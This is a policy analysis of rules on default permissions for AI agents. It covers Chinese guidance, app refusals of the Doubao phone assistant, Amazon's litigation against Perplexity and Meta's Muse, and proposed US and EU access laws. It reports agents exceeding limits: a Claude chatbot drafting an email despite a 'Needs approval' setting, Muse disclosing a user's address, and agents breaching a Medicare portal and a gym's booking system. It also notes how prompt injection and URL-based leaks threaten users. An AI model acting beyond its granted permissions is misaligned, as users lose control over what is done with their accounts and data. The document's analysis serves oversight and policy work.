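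- **Decisions the agent may take alone.** The agent need not ask, but users keep "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority" over what it does. That authority is worth little once an agent has sent an email. It would mean more if this class contained only actions that the user can stop or reverse, though item 6 sets no such test.

Item 6 also requires agents to stay within what the user has authorised. This matters most when a request is vague. Someone who asks an agent to "deal with" an invoice may or may not have authorised a payment. Tests of automatic review in coding agents have shown that software often misjudges such limits.

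The Opinions do not assign any particular action to a class. Geopolitechs lists the questions this leaves for product designers, such as whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans. Until officials or standards bodies answer them, makers will have to decide for themselves. Two companies could both claim to follow item 6 while one asked before every payment and the other asked only at setup.

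Technical standards are a likely way to settle some of this. The Opinions call for a system of agent standards and support mandatory ones in healthcare, transport, media and public security. A standard for hospital agents could, for instance, allow only the doctor to change a prescription. The list does not include office and household agents, which handle most of the inboxes and shopping accounts where a default would matter to ordinary users.

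Item 11 divides agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's own authority will decide which uses to allow. They can require filings, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. Geopolitechs expects the strictest treatment for agents in areas such as finance, healthcare, government services and the courts.

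For everyday entertainment and office work, item 11 relies on companies to assess themselves and report information, and on platforms and industry bodies to keep order. An agent like OpenClaw that sorted office email would probably fall under this lighter regime, while the same software in a bank's loan department could need testing before use. This division makes sense for specialised products but is harder to apply to a general agent, because its owner can move it from one regime to the other by connecting another account.

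The lighter regime also contains little about prompt injection, which can expose someone's private messages whether the agent belongs to a bank or a student. Other items cover security, including attack detection, permission management and the safety of add-on tools, but mostly as subjects for research and future standards.

Geopolitechs describes the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents exaggerated, because people can still impose hard limits such as credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. Unlike prompts, these limits work even when the user is not paying attention. But someone has to set them, and the Opinions do not specify starting values.

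The Opinions mainly direct the work of officials and encourage companies to regulate themselves. Item 6 sets no penalty for a permissive setting. Chinese companies still have good reason to take it seriously, because the bodies that issued it also supervise them and will help write any later rules.

The operative words show how similar the advice is, and how little of it has legal force.

| Text | Operative words on access | Whom it binds |
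|---|---|---|
| Dutch warning, February 2026 | "Major security risks" (translated) | Nobody |
| AEPD guide, February 2026 | "Only the data strictly necessary" | Nobody by itself, but the GDPR binds organisations |
| AEPD advice to users, October 2026 | Minimum access, "when the service lets you choose" (translated) | Nobody |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | "Never granting it broad or unrestricted access" | Nobody |
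| IMDA framework, January 2026 | "Only the minimum tools and data access needed" | Nobody, though organisations answer for their agents |
| China's Opinions, May 2026 | "Ensure agents do not exceed the scope of user authorization" | Directs officials, with no set default for makers |

### The Chinese industry pacts

Chinese companies have made two sets of promises since the Opinions appeared. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports 31 initial signatories, including Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcengine.

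The second pact, of 4 November, came from 20 founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, led by a research institute of the industry ministry. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. They include stronger security and protection of users' data and rights, but also faster adoption of agents in industry and better compatibility between companies' systems. None specifies a default setting. The founders accept oversight by industry associations and the public.

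Goals this general can conflict. An agent needs wide access to work smoothly across many companies' services, but that access must be limited to protect its user's data, and each signatory can decide which matters more. Voluntary promises about defaults also have a poor record when money is at stake, as Do Not Track showed. China's pacts may last longer because they have close state backing, but it would be hard to accuse a signatory that shipped a permissive agent of breaking its promise.

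### No required setting so far

None of these texts requires a particular default for agents. In Europe, neither the GDPR nor the Cyber Resilience Act specifies what an agent may do before its user changes the settings.

Australia may legislate next. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the government was planning tougher AI rules after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable". Restrictive defaults for users' accounts would be an odd response, though, because the agent got into a system that belonged to somebody else and, as with the gym bookings, the people harmed had no settings to adjust.

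The main bills in the US Congress concern the models behind agents more than the agents' settings. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three of them in December 2026. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none has become law. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability could push companies towards tighter defaults without officials having to choose them. It could also push companies to send users more approval requests than they can sensibly answer, so that the companies can blame the users afterwards.

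### Who would owe the duty for open-source agents

If a law required every agent to start without permission to send email, the maker of a commercial agent would have to comply, and a regulator could fine a maker that didn't. It is less clear who would be responsible for OpenClaw's compliance, because many people write the code, anyone may republish it, and each owner runs a separate copy.

A mandated default lets people change the settings, so their ability to do so is not in itself a problem. Most owners probably install the official version and leave much of it alone, so a safe setting there would protect many of them. The difficulty is finding someone the law can require to use that setting, and stopping others from distributing a less restrictive copy.

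The project's developers are the obvious candidates for a duty to set restrictive defaults, because they write the installer and their changes in early 2026 show that they can alter the default for every new copy. But fines might persuade volunteers to stop publishing, and another group could release the same code with sending switched on, perhaps from a country without the rule. OpenClaw had three names within a few months, and criminals impersonated it under one of them. A duty on the official developers would not have applied to these impostors. A recall, which China's Opinions provide for in sensitive sectors, would be just as hard to carry out, because no company can withdraw copies that are already on people's computers.

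A law could put the duty on the owner instead. This works fairly well for organisations. The AEPD advises that employees use only assistants their employer has authorised, and that the employer remains responsible for clients' data. It makes little sense for private individuals, because a legal duty to keep sending switched off would amount to a ban, and enforcing it would mean inspecting home computers.

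Companies that sell OpenClaw ready to use, or rent out computers with it already installed, are better targets for a rule on defaults. A regulator can identify them, buy the product and check the settings it starts with. Their customers also likely include people with less technical knowledge, who gain most from a safe default. The Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach. Such a rule would still not cover people who download the agent directly.

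The companies that supply the AI model also have some influence, because OpenClaw relies on a model such as ChatGPT or Claude to decide what to do. A supplier could refuse to serve agents that lack certain protections, but it would see only the text the agent sent and would have to trust the software's report of its own settings. Owners could also switch to a model they can download and run themselves.

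Limits are harder to evade when the service an agent connects to enforces them. An email provider that gives an agent read-only access will reject any message it tries to send, whatever the owner has changed in the agent's code. The provider could offer read-only access first and require a separate step to allow sending. This would work for both commercial and open-source agents, as long as they connect through the provider's official channel. But an agent that controls a browser and uses its owner's saved login may look to the provider like the owner.

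China's Opinions propose exploring one way around that, a registration platform that would give agents digital identities and record their developers, deployment and certifications. Services could then recognise an agent and set its access based on that record. A hobbyist's modified copy might never qualify, even if it were safer than the registered products. Enforcement through email providers, shops and banks would also give those companies a say in which agents their customers may use, and some of them sell their own agents.

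## Apps that refuse agents: the Doubao phone and Amazon v. Perplexity

Services that an agent connects to can enforce limits its user cannot remove, and since late 2025 some of the largest have refused agents altogether. Their refusals involve a second default, which determines whether an agent authorised by its user may enter an app unless the app's owner objects, or must stay out until the owner agrees. Users can change the agent's own defaults, but they cannot override an owner's refusal.

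### The Doubao phone's first week

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, developed Doubao Phone Assistant with the phone brand Nubia. The assistant reads the screen and simulates taps, swipes and typing, so it can operate an app even if the app's developer has done nothing to support it. If a user asks for a milk tea, the assistant opens a delivery app, picks a shop and fills in the order. The user then confirms the payment.

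The first phone to carry the Doubao assistant, the Nubia M153, went on sale on 1 December 2025 as a technical preview. A finance column by 符 (2026), *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀*, describes what followed day by day. From 2 December, WeChat, China's main messaging app, logged out some people who let the assistant operate it and warned them of an abnormal login environment. Doubao withdrew the WeChat function the next day. Users then reported trouble logging in to Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and some banking apps displayed risk warnings. On 5 December, Doubao restricted automation in finance apps, games and apps that pay rewards for activity, and offered to work out rules with app makers.

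WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security controls might have reacted. This is plausible, since software operating an account can look much like a thief using it. But WeChat's owner, Tencent, also makes a rival AI assistant, and outsiders could not tell whether the response was for security or commercial reasons.

### A protocol for saying no

Doubao tried to make such refusals explicit. On 14 September 2026, two days before its second phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale, it published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol. The protocol lets developers allow or refuse the assistant by app, by page and by intended action (Yicai Global, *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone Assistant*, 2026). They can also forbid only certain operations, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content (罗, *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*,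 2026). A shop could therefore let the assistant compare prices but not place orders.

The protocol also, in effect, moved developers from opt-in to opt-out. For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only the phone's system apps, ByteDance's own apps and a few others whose developers had agreed in advance, according to 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*. After 14 October, Doubao would gradually extend the assistant to every app whose developer had not refused. Developers can still refuse later, and Doubao says it will respond within three working days.

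By mid-October, 151 apps had refused. Other outlets counted 153 or 155 on the same list.

| Company | Apps that refused | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 65 | WeChat, QQ, the game Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba | 23 | Taobao, the payment app Alipay, the AI app Qwen |
| Kuaishou | 14 | The short-video app Kuaishou, the video generator Kling AI |
| Meituan | 11 | The delivery and local services app Meituan |
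| Others | 38 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, large banks, the three main telecom operators |

Tencent and Alibaba account for 58% of the list. Users can still open these apps by hand, but the assistant cannot carry out tasks in them. This rules out what most owners of the phone would most want to delegate, such as answering messages, shopping and ordering food.

A week later the list had grown to 166 apps, with 22 new names, including the ride-hailing company Didi and the classifieds site 58.com. The total rose by only 15, presumably because Doubao had merged its separate entries for financial apps into one category. 凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026) reports that Doubao now restricts its own assistant in banking, payments, lending and similar services without waiting for the apps to refuse. For these apps at least, an agent maker chose a restrictive default itself, though regulatory pressure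 may have contributed.

The list is a poor measure of how many developers object to agents. Companies with legal departments read the protocol and sent in refusals within a month, but small developers who have never heard of it have opened their apps to automation by default. Doubao may therefore have wide access to minor apps and little access to the apps people use every day.

### Why the apps refuse

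The list includes no reasons for the refusals, but 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests some that vary by type of app. Social apps hold private messages, including messages from people who never agreed to let an assistant read them. Shops and delivery services have to work out who is responsible when an agent orders or refunds the wrong thing. Banks must follow stricter identity rules. Competitive games ban automated play because it is a common form of cheating, and Tencent forbids unauthorised outside software in its games.

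That last rule may explain a conflict on 24 September, when NaviX Ultra owners reported that Honor of Kings had logged them out. Doubao said its assistant had not operated Tencent's games, and nobody has confirmed the cause. If the game logged them out just because the assistant was on the phone, owners could lose access to an app even when they use it by hand.

DeepSeek and Kimi probably refused because their makers do not want to become suppliers behind someone else's assistant. Security does not easily explain the refusals, because a chatbot handles no payments or game scores worth protecting. Taobao has a similar worry on a larger scale. If people ask Doubao to compare phones and find the best value, Taobao may still make the sale but loses the chance to show them its own recommendations and advertisements.

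Tencent is open to some agents. In June 2026 it began letting developers of WeChat mini-programs, small services that run inside WeChat, open them to AI. The first testers included Meituan, KFC and Didi. Tencent is also working with phone makers, including Honor, to let a phone's agent use some WeChat functions with permission. Under this system, an agent can do nothing until the developer authorises it. This is safer than having the agent read the screen, because the developer decides exactly which functions to offer. Tencent also keeps control over which agents get access.

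### The debate over dual authorisation

The central issue, which Chinese lawyers call "dual authorisation", is whether an agent needs the app's consent as well as the user's. *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外* (宁, 2026) reports on a seminar at Fudan University's law school where most speakers opposed requiring the app's consent for everyday tasks.

Supporters of agent access mainly argue that an agent is the user's tool. Zhai Wei, of East China University of Political Science and Law, said that current agents have no strong will of their own, so an agent fetching its user's data carries out the user's decision. Chinese law gives people a right to move their personal data between services, which Zhai thinks supports access across apps. Qu Ran, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the right to choose in consumer law covers comparing and checking products as well as buying them, and that people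 should not lose a tool that helps them do this just because it uses AI.

This argument is strongest for a task the user could do by hand with no effect on anyone else. It is weaker for chat apps, which also hold other people's messages. Scale also weakens it, because a shop that can serve a customer who checks a price twice a day may struggle with an agent that checks it every minute.

The speakers accepted an extra safeguard for payments and other sensitive matters, but found it hard to say which matters count as sensitive. Bao Ding Yurui, of Renmin University, suggested treating whatever an agent declares on instruction as the user's own declaration, with possible exceptions for public safety and major personal or property interests. Li Shigang, of Fudan, objected that people disagree about what counts as "major", and that a vague exception would leave buyers and sellers unsure whether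 a sale was binding.

Chi Cheng, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, proposed letting agents look things up and book tickets, while users would handle or separately confirm any action that disposes of assets or involves proving identity. Chi argued that courts should weigh the benefit to users, the effect on competition and whether the app had a milder technical option than a block. He rejected the views that bypassing an app's controls is always illegal and that whatever a user wants is legitimate.

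Two speakers thought commercial interest was the most realistic explanation for the blocks, and that security was often the reason given in public. They may be right, but neither 宁 nor the seminar's critics offer evidence about particular apps, and the article quotes nobody from Tencent or Alibaba. Agent makers have some grounds to challenge a refusal under China's rules on abuse of dominance and on malicious incompatibility between products. However, dominance is hard to prove in a Chinese court, and a decision could take years. Item 6 of China's Implementation Opinions sorts an agent's decisions by the authority they need, but it concerns the user's authorisation and does not settle whether an app must also consent.

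### Amazon's suit and the injunction

An American court considered a similar dispute over Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

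Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. If entering a website against its owner's wishes counted as hacking, any owner could exclude agents by telling their makers to stop, even if users had given the agents permission.

In March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy data obtained that way. The order never took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March.

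Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. It also argued on competition grounds that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and keep showing customers advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

### Why the appeals court lifted it

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

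According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon had shown the loss. The appeal depended on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

The judges looked at how Comet works. It runs on the customer's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser does. When the customer gives the Assistant a task, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

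The hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read to mean a person. The Assistant is a tool, so it could not be the one accessing Amazon. The judges also relied on an earlier Supreme Court ruling that defined access as entering a computer system or part of it. Receiving a screenshot and sending an instruction does not meet that definition. They concluded that the customer accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. California's law may define access more broadly, but it also applies only to a person who causes unauthorised access, so the second claim failed for the same reason.

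Amazon had relied on an earlier case in which Facebook defeated Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. The judges found that neither side's precedents fitted well. They also did not decide whether the Assistant is more like a browser filling in an address or, as Amazon argued, something much more active. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

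Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September.

### What the ruling leaves open

Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its decision to the evidence at this early stage and said it was not setting broader principles for agents or for liability under other laws. The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon could still win.

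The result also depends on where the software runs. When an OpenAI dot shops, OpenAI's machines contact the store directly. A court could decide that OpenAI is therefore the one accessing the store, even if the dot buys the same television for the same customer. Coverage under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on a similar technical detail.

The ruling also does not require Amazon to admit agents. Amazon can still forbid them in its terms and try to detect and block them. On 20 September, ten days after losing its request for a rehearing, it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had earlier declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

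Amazon says agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". It compares them to delivery apps, which it says have the same obligation towards restaurants. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app sells a restaurant's food to the public, while an agent uses an account that its user already has with the shop.

Some of Amazon's specific complaints are easier to justify. It says that Muse does not identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised product pages. This may hurt some shoppers, and it certainly hurts Amazon, which sells advertising on those pages.

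On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers. If the statement was about how Comet connects to Amazon, the accusation could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling. The contract claims are difficult for another reason. The conditions of use are an agreement with the customer, so a shop that enforced them strictly could punish the customer the agent was meant to help.

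### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate would replace this contest with a right of access. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051.

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would let people designate an agent to act for them on large online platforms, and would require the platforms to admit the agent on the same terms as the user (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*). *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) puts the threshold for a large platform at 50 million American customers or subscribers.

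Only agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would have this right. In return, they would owe their users duties similar to those of a lawyer or trustee, and no contract could waive these duties. An agent could not benefit itself at its user's expense, ignore the user's directions or pass its authority to another agent without express consent. It would also have to keep real-time records of its actions. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill as introduced also bars providers from using the data for advertising or behavioural profiling.

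A platform could still refuse an agent for privacy or security reasons, but it would have to meet conditions that Doubao's protocol lacks. It would have to file its security standards with the FTC, which would make them public. If it refused an agent, it would have to publish a report explaining why and give the provider time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days). The provider could appeal to the FTC. To deal with excessive traffic, a platform could set reasonable limits on requests and charge agents that exceeded them. A platform with its own agent would have to give rivals functionally equivalent access.

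The bill is more about whether agents get access than about what they may do without asking the user. Warner's summary includes no required default permission. However, the FTC could write special terms for commercial settings that define the scope of an agent's access, taking into account privacy, financial security and personal safety. It could presumably use these terms to set restrictive defaults, such as letting an agent browse but not buy until the user allows it.

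Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill leaves open who pays when an agent misunderstands a request or is manipulated by a prompt injection. An agent told to book "a good hotel in New York", for example, might choose a far more expensive room than its user expected. The bill is also written for agents that enter through a separate interface, and does not address those that control the user's browser, as Comet does. Goodman doubts that anyone can yet verify an agent's loyalty, because its records may not reliably show why it acted. An honest mistake about what a user wanted may also be hard to distinguish from a choice that favoured the provider.

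The bill's registration provision is the part most relevant to security, since it would give the FTC someone to hold responsible. It could leave out hobbyists who modify OpenClaw, as could the registration platform that China's Opinions propose. The bill was still in committee when Davis Wright Tremaine reviewed it, and it lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Europe's rules for gatekeepers

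The European Union already has a law of this kind, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Gatekeepers that run an operating system or virtual assistant must give outside developers free access to the same features that their own services use. They may restrict access to protect the system's integrity, but only as far as strictly necessary, and they must justify the restriction.

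In January 2026 the European Commission opened a proceeding to specify what this duty requires of Google's Android. It covers how rival AI companies can use the phone features available to Google's own AI services, such as Gemini, as effectively as Google's services do. One example is how a user wakes an assistant. An assistant that users have to open by hand is at a disadvantage to one that answers a spoken command, even if both have the same permission to read email.

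In the other European case, Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms in October 2025 to exclude general-purpose AI chatbots, while its own Meta AI stayed in the app. The Commission opened an investigation that December. Mei Zhen, chief legal officer of a Chinese software company, told the Fudan seminar that the Commission had since issued an interim order requiring Meta to readmit outside assistants. Mei mentioned the order while explaining the DMA, but the Commission had opened the case under ordinary competition law. It reached that order within nine months, much faster than Germany settled its case over Apple's tracking prompt, but an interim order can change when the investigation ends.

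Goodman warns that the Commission has found the DMA's interoperability rules hard to enforce against Meta and Apple. The duty on operating systems also does not cover the Doubao dispute, because it could make a phone maker share its system's features with a rival agent but would not make a separate shopping or banking app give that agent access.

### What a default position is worth

The agent that comes with the phone may have a large advantage even if rivals have the same access. The best measurement of such an advantage comes from web search. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), the economist Hunt Allcott and four co-authors ran a field experiment with American desktop users to find out why so many stay with Google.

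Economists required some Google users to choose a search engine, which raised the market share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. They paid others to use Bing for two weeks, and 33% of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterwards. When they changed the default from Google to Bing, many users did not switch back, which they attribute largely to inattention. Using a model, they estimate that Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points if people had accurate beliefs about its quality, were attentive and could switch without effort.

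The results suggest that a choice screen does little when people have tried only one of the options. Someone setting up a phone would probably pick the agent whose name they know, so a law that required only a choice would change few outcomes. Letting people try a rival agent with full access might change more. An app that refuses outside agents prevents this, so users never find out what the rival could do for them.

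Search engines are an imperfect comparison. A person can try Bing for one query and lose almost nothing, while an agent becomes more useful as it learns its user's habits and connects to more accounts. Switching agents is likely to be harder, so the starting position would be more valuable. But people may notice a bad agent sooner than a slightly worse search result, especially if the agent books the wrong flight.

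### When a restrictive default favours the built-in agent

Phone makers are building their own agents. Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026) reports that three Honor phones and one from the Chinese company STEPX received government approval in late September 2026. Honor has built its agent framework into the phone's operating system, whereas Doubao's assistant operates other companies' apps directly.

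This difference could decide which agents a restrictive default would disadvantage. Suppose a law said that no agent may read the screen until the user switches that on. Doubao's assistant would start with almost no access, while an assistant built into the operating system might start with full access because it could get the same calendar entries and messages through internal functions. To avoid this, lawmakers could define the default by the data an agent obtains and the actions it takes, whatever technique it uses.

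Equal treatment would also have to cover exceptions. During Doubao's 30-day notice, the assistant could use ByteDance's apps but not most others. ByteDance obviously had the right to admit its own assistant, and most other developers had not yet answered. But if a dominant phone maker did the same under a legal default, its agent could use the company's email, maps and payment apps from the first day, while a rival agent waited for permission. The law could require the phone maker either to open those apps to a rival that the user had authorised, or to make its own agent wait for the same permission.

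Stated reasons for refusing agents would help most if they applied to particular actions. A bank that fears fraud has a good reason to stop an agent from making transfers, but a weaker one to stop it from reading a balance. Doubao's protocol already lets developers refuse particular actions. A law could require large apps to specify which actions they refuse, and to leave the rest open to any agent the user has authorised.

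Officials could judge a company's stated reason for blocking an outside agent by looking at what the company lets its own agent do. If Amazon's assistant may place an order from a spoken request, Amazon would have to explain why the same request is dangerous when it comes from Muse. Amazon might have a good answer, for example that Muse stores passwords, and Meta would then know what to fix.

Smaller services need more freedom to refuse. The Australian gym whose booking system an agent altered had no rival agent of its own to protect. Under a threshold like the AI AGENT Act's, a business that size could keep excluding agents without writing a report about it.

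## Which agent defaults a law could require, and what each would cost

If large apps have to admit outside agents, the agents' default permissions will matter more, because a badly configured agent can do damage in more places. Lawmakers who want to set those defaults can learn from eight cases.

| Case | Who set the default | Did firms oppose it? | How hard it was to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
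| Automatic pension enrolment | Employers, and now US law for most new plans | No | Easy, at any time | Participation rose from 37% to 86% at one company, but lasting savings at nine firms rose by only 0.6% of pay |
| Overdraft fees | The Federal Reserve | Many banks did | Easy, and banks could keep asking | 84% of accounts stayed, but only about 55% of those that overdrew most |
| Cookie consent | EU law | Sites that live on advertising did | One click, and every site could ask | Only 11.8% of 680 websites met three basic conditions for consent |
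| Apple's tracking prompt | Apple | Advertisers and app makers did | One tap, but each app could ask only once | Most people refused, though some tracking continued by other means |
| Factory passwords | California and UK law | Hardly | Users had no reason to leave | Easy to check, with little evidence on attacks |
| Claude Code's permission prompts | Anthropic | Anthropic itself replaced it | One click on some prompts | Users approved 97% of prompts and started 25% of sessions in bypass mode |
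| OpenClaw's messaging-only start | The project's developers | No fees were at stake | Owners had to add tools | The developers soon restored the other tools |
| Doubao's access to apps | ByteDance, which let its assistant in unless an app refused | Large app owners did | Users could not override a refusal | 166 apps refused |

These cases differ too much to isolate a single cause, but they suggest two common reasons why defaults fail. A firm that loses money from the default may persuade people to switch, as banks did with overdrafts. Or the default may block what people installed the product to do, so they switch without being persuaded. A strict switching rule of the kind Ayres describes helps in the first case, but in the second it mostly annoys people who have a good reason to switch.

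### Four tests for a default

A restrictive default is worth requiring only if it is safer in practice. Claude Code's old default looked strict because it asked before every command, but most people in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous commands. A fair comparison of defaults also includes the settings people switch to when they lose patience.

A restrictive default works only if users keep it, especially those most at risk. By that test, the overdraft rule did well on average but much worse among the customers who paid most of the fees. For agents, the equivalent group is probably people who connect their main inbox and a payment card, then let the agent read mail from strangers.

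An inspector has to be able to check a required default. Ideally, the inspector installs a fresh copy of the agent, changes no settings and tries the restricted action. If a rule depends on how the maker describes the agent's purpose, the maker can make the kind of argument that TikTok made about public accounts.

The burden of a restrictive default also has to fall on the right people. Users may lose help they wanted, and small developers or makers of rival agents may lose customers. If an agent's access mostly harms people other than its user, a default that the user can switch off is probably the wrong tool, and a ban may be fairer.

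### What agents ship with now

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 to see what users could control.

| Agent | Who approved actions | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | The user, but sometimes automatic review without notice | Turn off that review without blocking the tool |
| Claude Cowork (works with files on a computer) | The user | Withdraw a folder permission from a session |
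| ChatGPT chat mode | The user, every time | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Nobody, for actions in its remote browser | Set any permissions for that browser |
| Codex | The user, with automatic review available but off | Use automatic review for some tools and not others |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". A technical log marked the request as needing no approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the prompt. A draft does little harm, but a maker's settings page could comply with an "ask first" law while its agent still acted without asking. An inspector would have to test the agent's behaviour as well as check its settings.

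Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their products since June 2026, so a law that described the menus of that month would already be out of date. Anthropic has made automatic review the default in most of its apps, and OpenAI's help pages now describe a level at which ChatGPT acts in a connected app without prompts.

Researchers have no finished design to offer lawmakers. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems. Twelve tried to reduce the user's effort, eleven used formally precise rules, and twelve enforced limits without relying on an AI model's judgement. None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

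OpenAI's dots already have several restrictions that a law might require, though OpenAI chose them and can change them. A dot works with the apps its user chooses to connect, although OpenAI says it starts with context from ChatGPT's memory. It also looks for ways to help when the user is away, and *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) says it uses read-only tools for this background work. Purchases need approval, and OpenAI also lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts.

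Michael and Roesner cite a Guardian report from September 2026 that Meta's Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, and a buyer came to the house. A confirmation prompt might have prevented this, but it would have had to show the address. Asking only "Reply to buyer?" would not have helped.

### Accounts, reading and changing

The easiest default to require is that an agent starts with no accounts connected. An inspector can check compliance by signing in as a new user and seeing what the agent can already read. Users lose nothing until they want help with an account, and connecting one usually takes little time. The rule would matter most for assistants built into a phone or an office suite, because their makers may already hold the user's mail and could treat it as connected from the start.

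This default protects an account only until the user connects it, and the law would need to define "account" narrowly. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. Unless each website counted separately, one connection could open dozens of accounts. Users also can't make every access decision at setup because, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, an agent often works out which data it needs during a task.

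A law could require agents to have read-only access to a connected account until the user allows changes. This would prevent wrong bookings and deleted emails. An email provider can enforce the limit whatever the agent attempts, and an inspector can check it with a test account. People who want summaries would probably keep the default, but those who want the agent to send mail would quickly change it and lose little time.

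Read-only access does much less to prevent data theft, because an agent that can open web pages can still leak text by including it in a web address it opens. To prevent this, the default would also have to limit which sites the agent can contact after it has read private data, which would block ordinary research. Reading data is also hard to separate from changing it in a browser, where opening a link may confirm a booking.

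### Confirmation, caps and expiry

Confirmation suits payments best, because most people make few purchases in a day and the price is much of what they need to know. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that ChatGPT Wallet also limits what an attacker could steal, because the agent pays with a token instead of the card number. Some unrequested spending still gets past confirmation prompts. Among Yan's participants who approved every action, about a third accepted a $12 travel insurance policy and a similar share accepted a $25 lounge pass. Neither purchase was part of the task, though some people may have liked the idea.

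Confirmation prompts are a weaker safeguard for deletions because people may not remember what is in a file. A law could instead require agents to keep deleted items recoverable for 30 days. This safeguard wouldn't rely on anyone paying attention, and its main cost would be storage, but users would need a way to erase sensitive items immediately.

A default for messages is harder to set, because someone who delegates a busy inbox may send fifty a day, and a prompt for each would soon cause approval fatigue. Asking only before the first message to a new recipient would produce far fewer prompts and could still catch an agent forwarding mail to an attacker. This rule might have missed Muse's disclosure, though, if the user had already approved the conversation with the buyer.

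A spending cap limits the loss even when nobody is monitoring the agent. With a cap of $100 a month, a hijacked agent can waste at most $100 a month, and an inspector can test the limit with a $101 order. The right amount varies too much between users for lawmakers to choose it, so they could require a cap and make each user set it. The card issuer would be best placed to enforce the cap, because otherwise someone with three agents could have three separate caps on one card.

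The drawbacks of expiring access depend on when it ends. Few people would mind if an agent lost access to an account it had not used for 30 days. But if all access ended every 30 days, recurring jobs would stop, and users would get renewal prompts that they might approve without reading. Users should also be able to end access whenever they like, which Claude Cowork's folder permissions did not allow when Michael and Roesner tested them.

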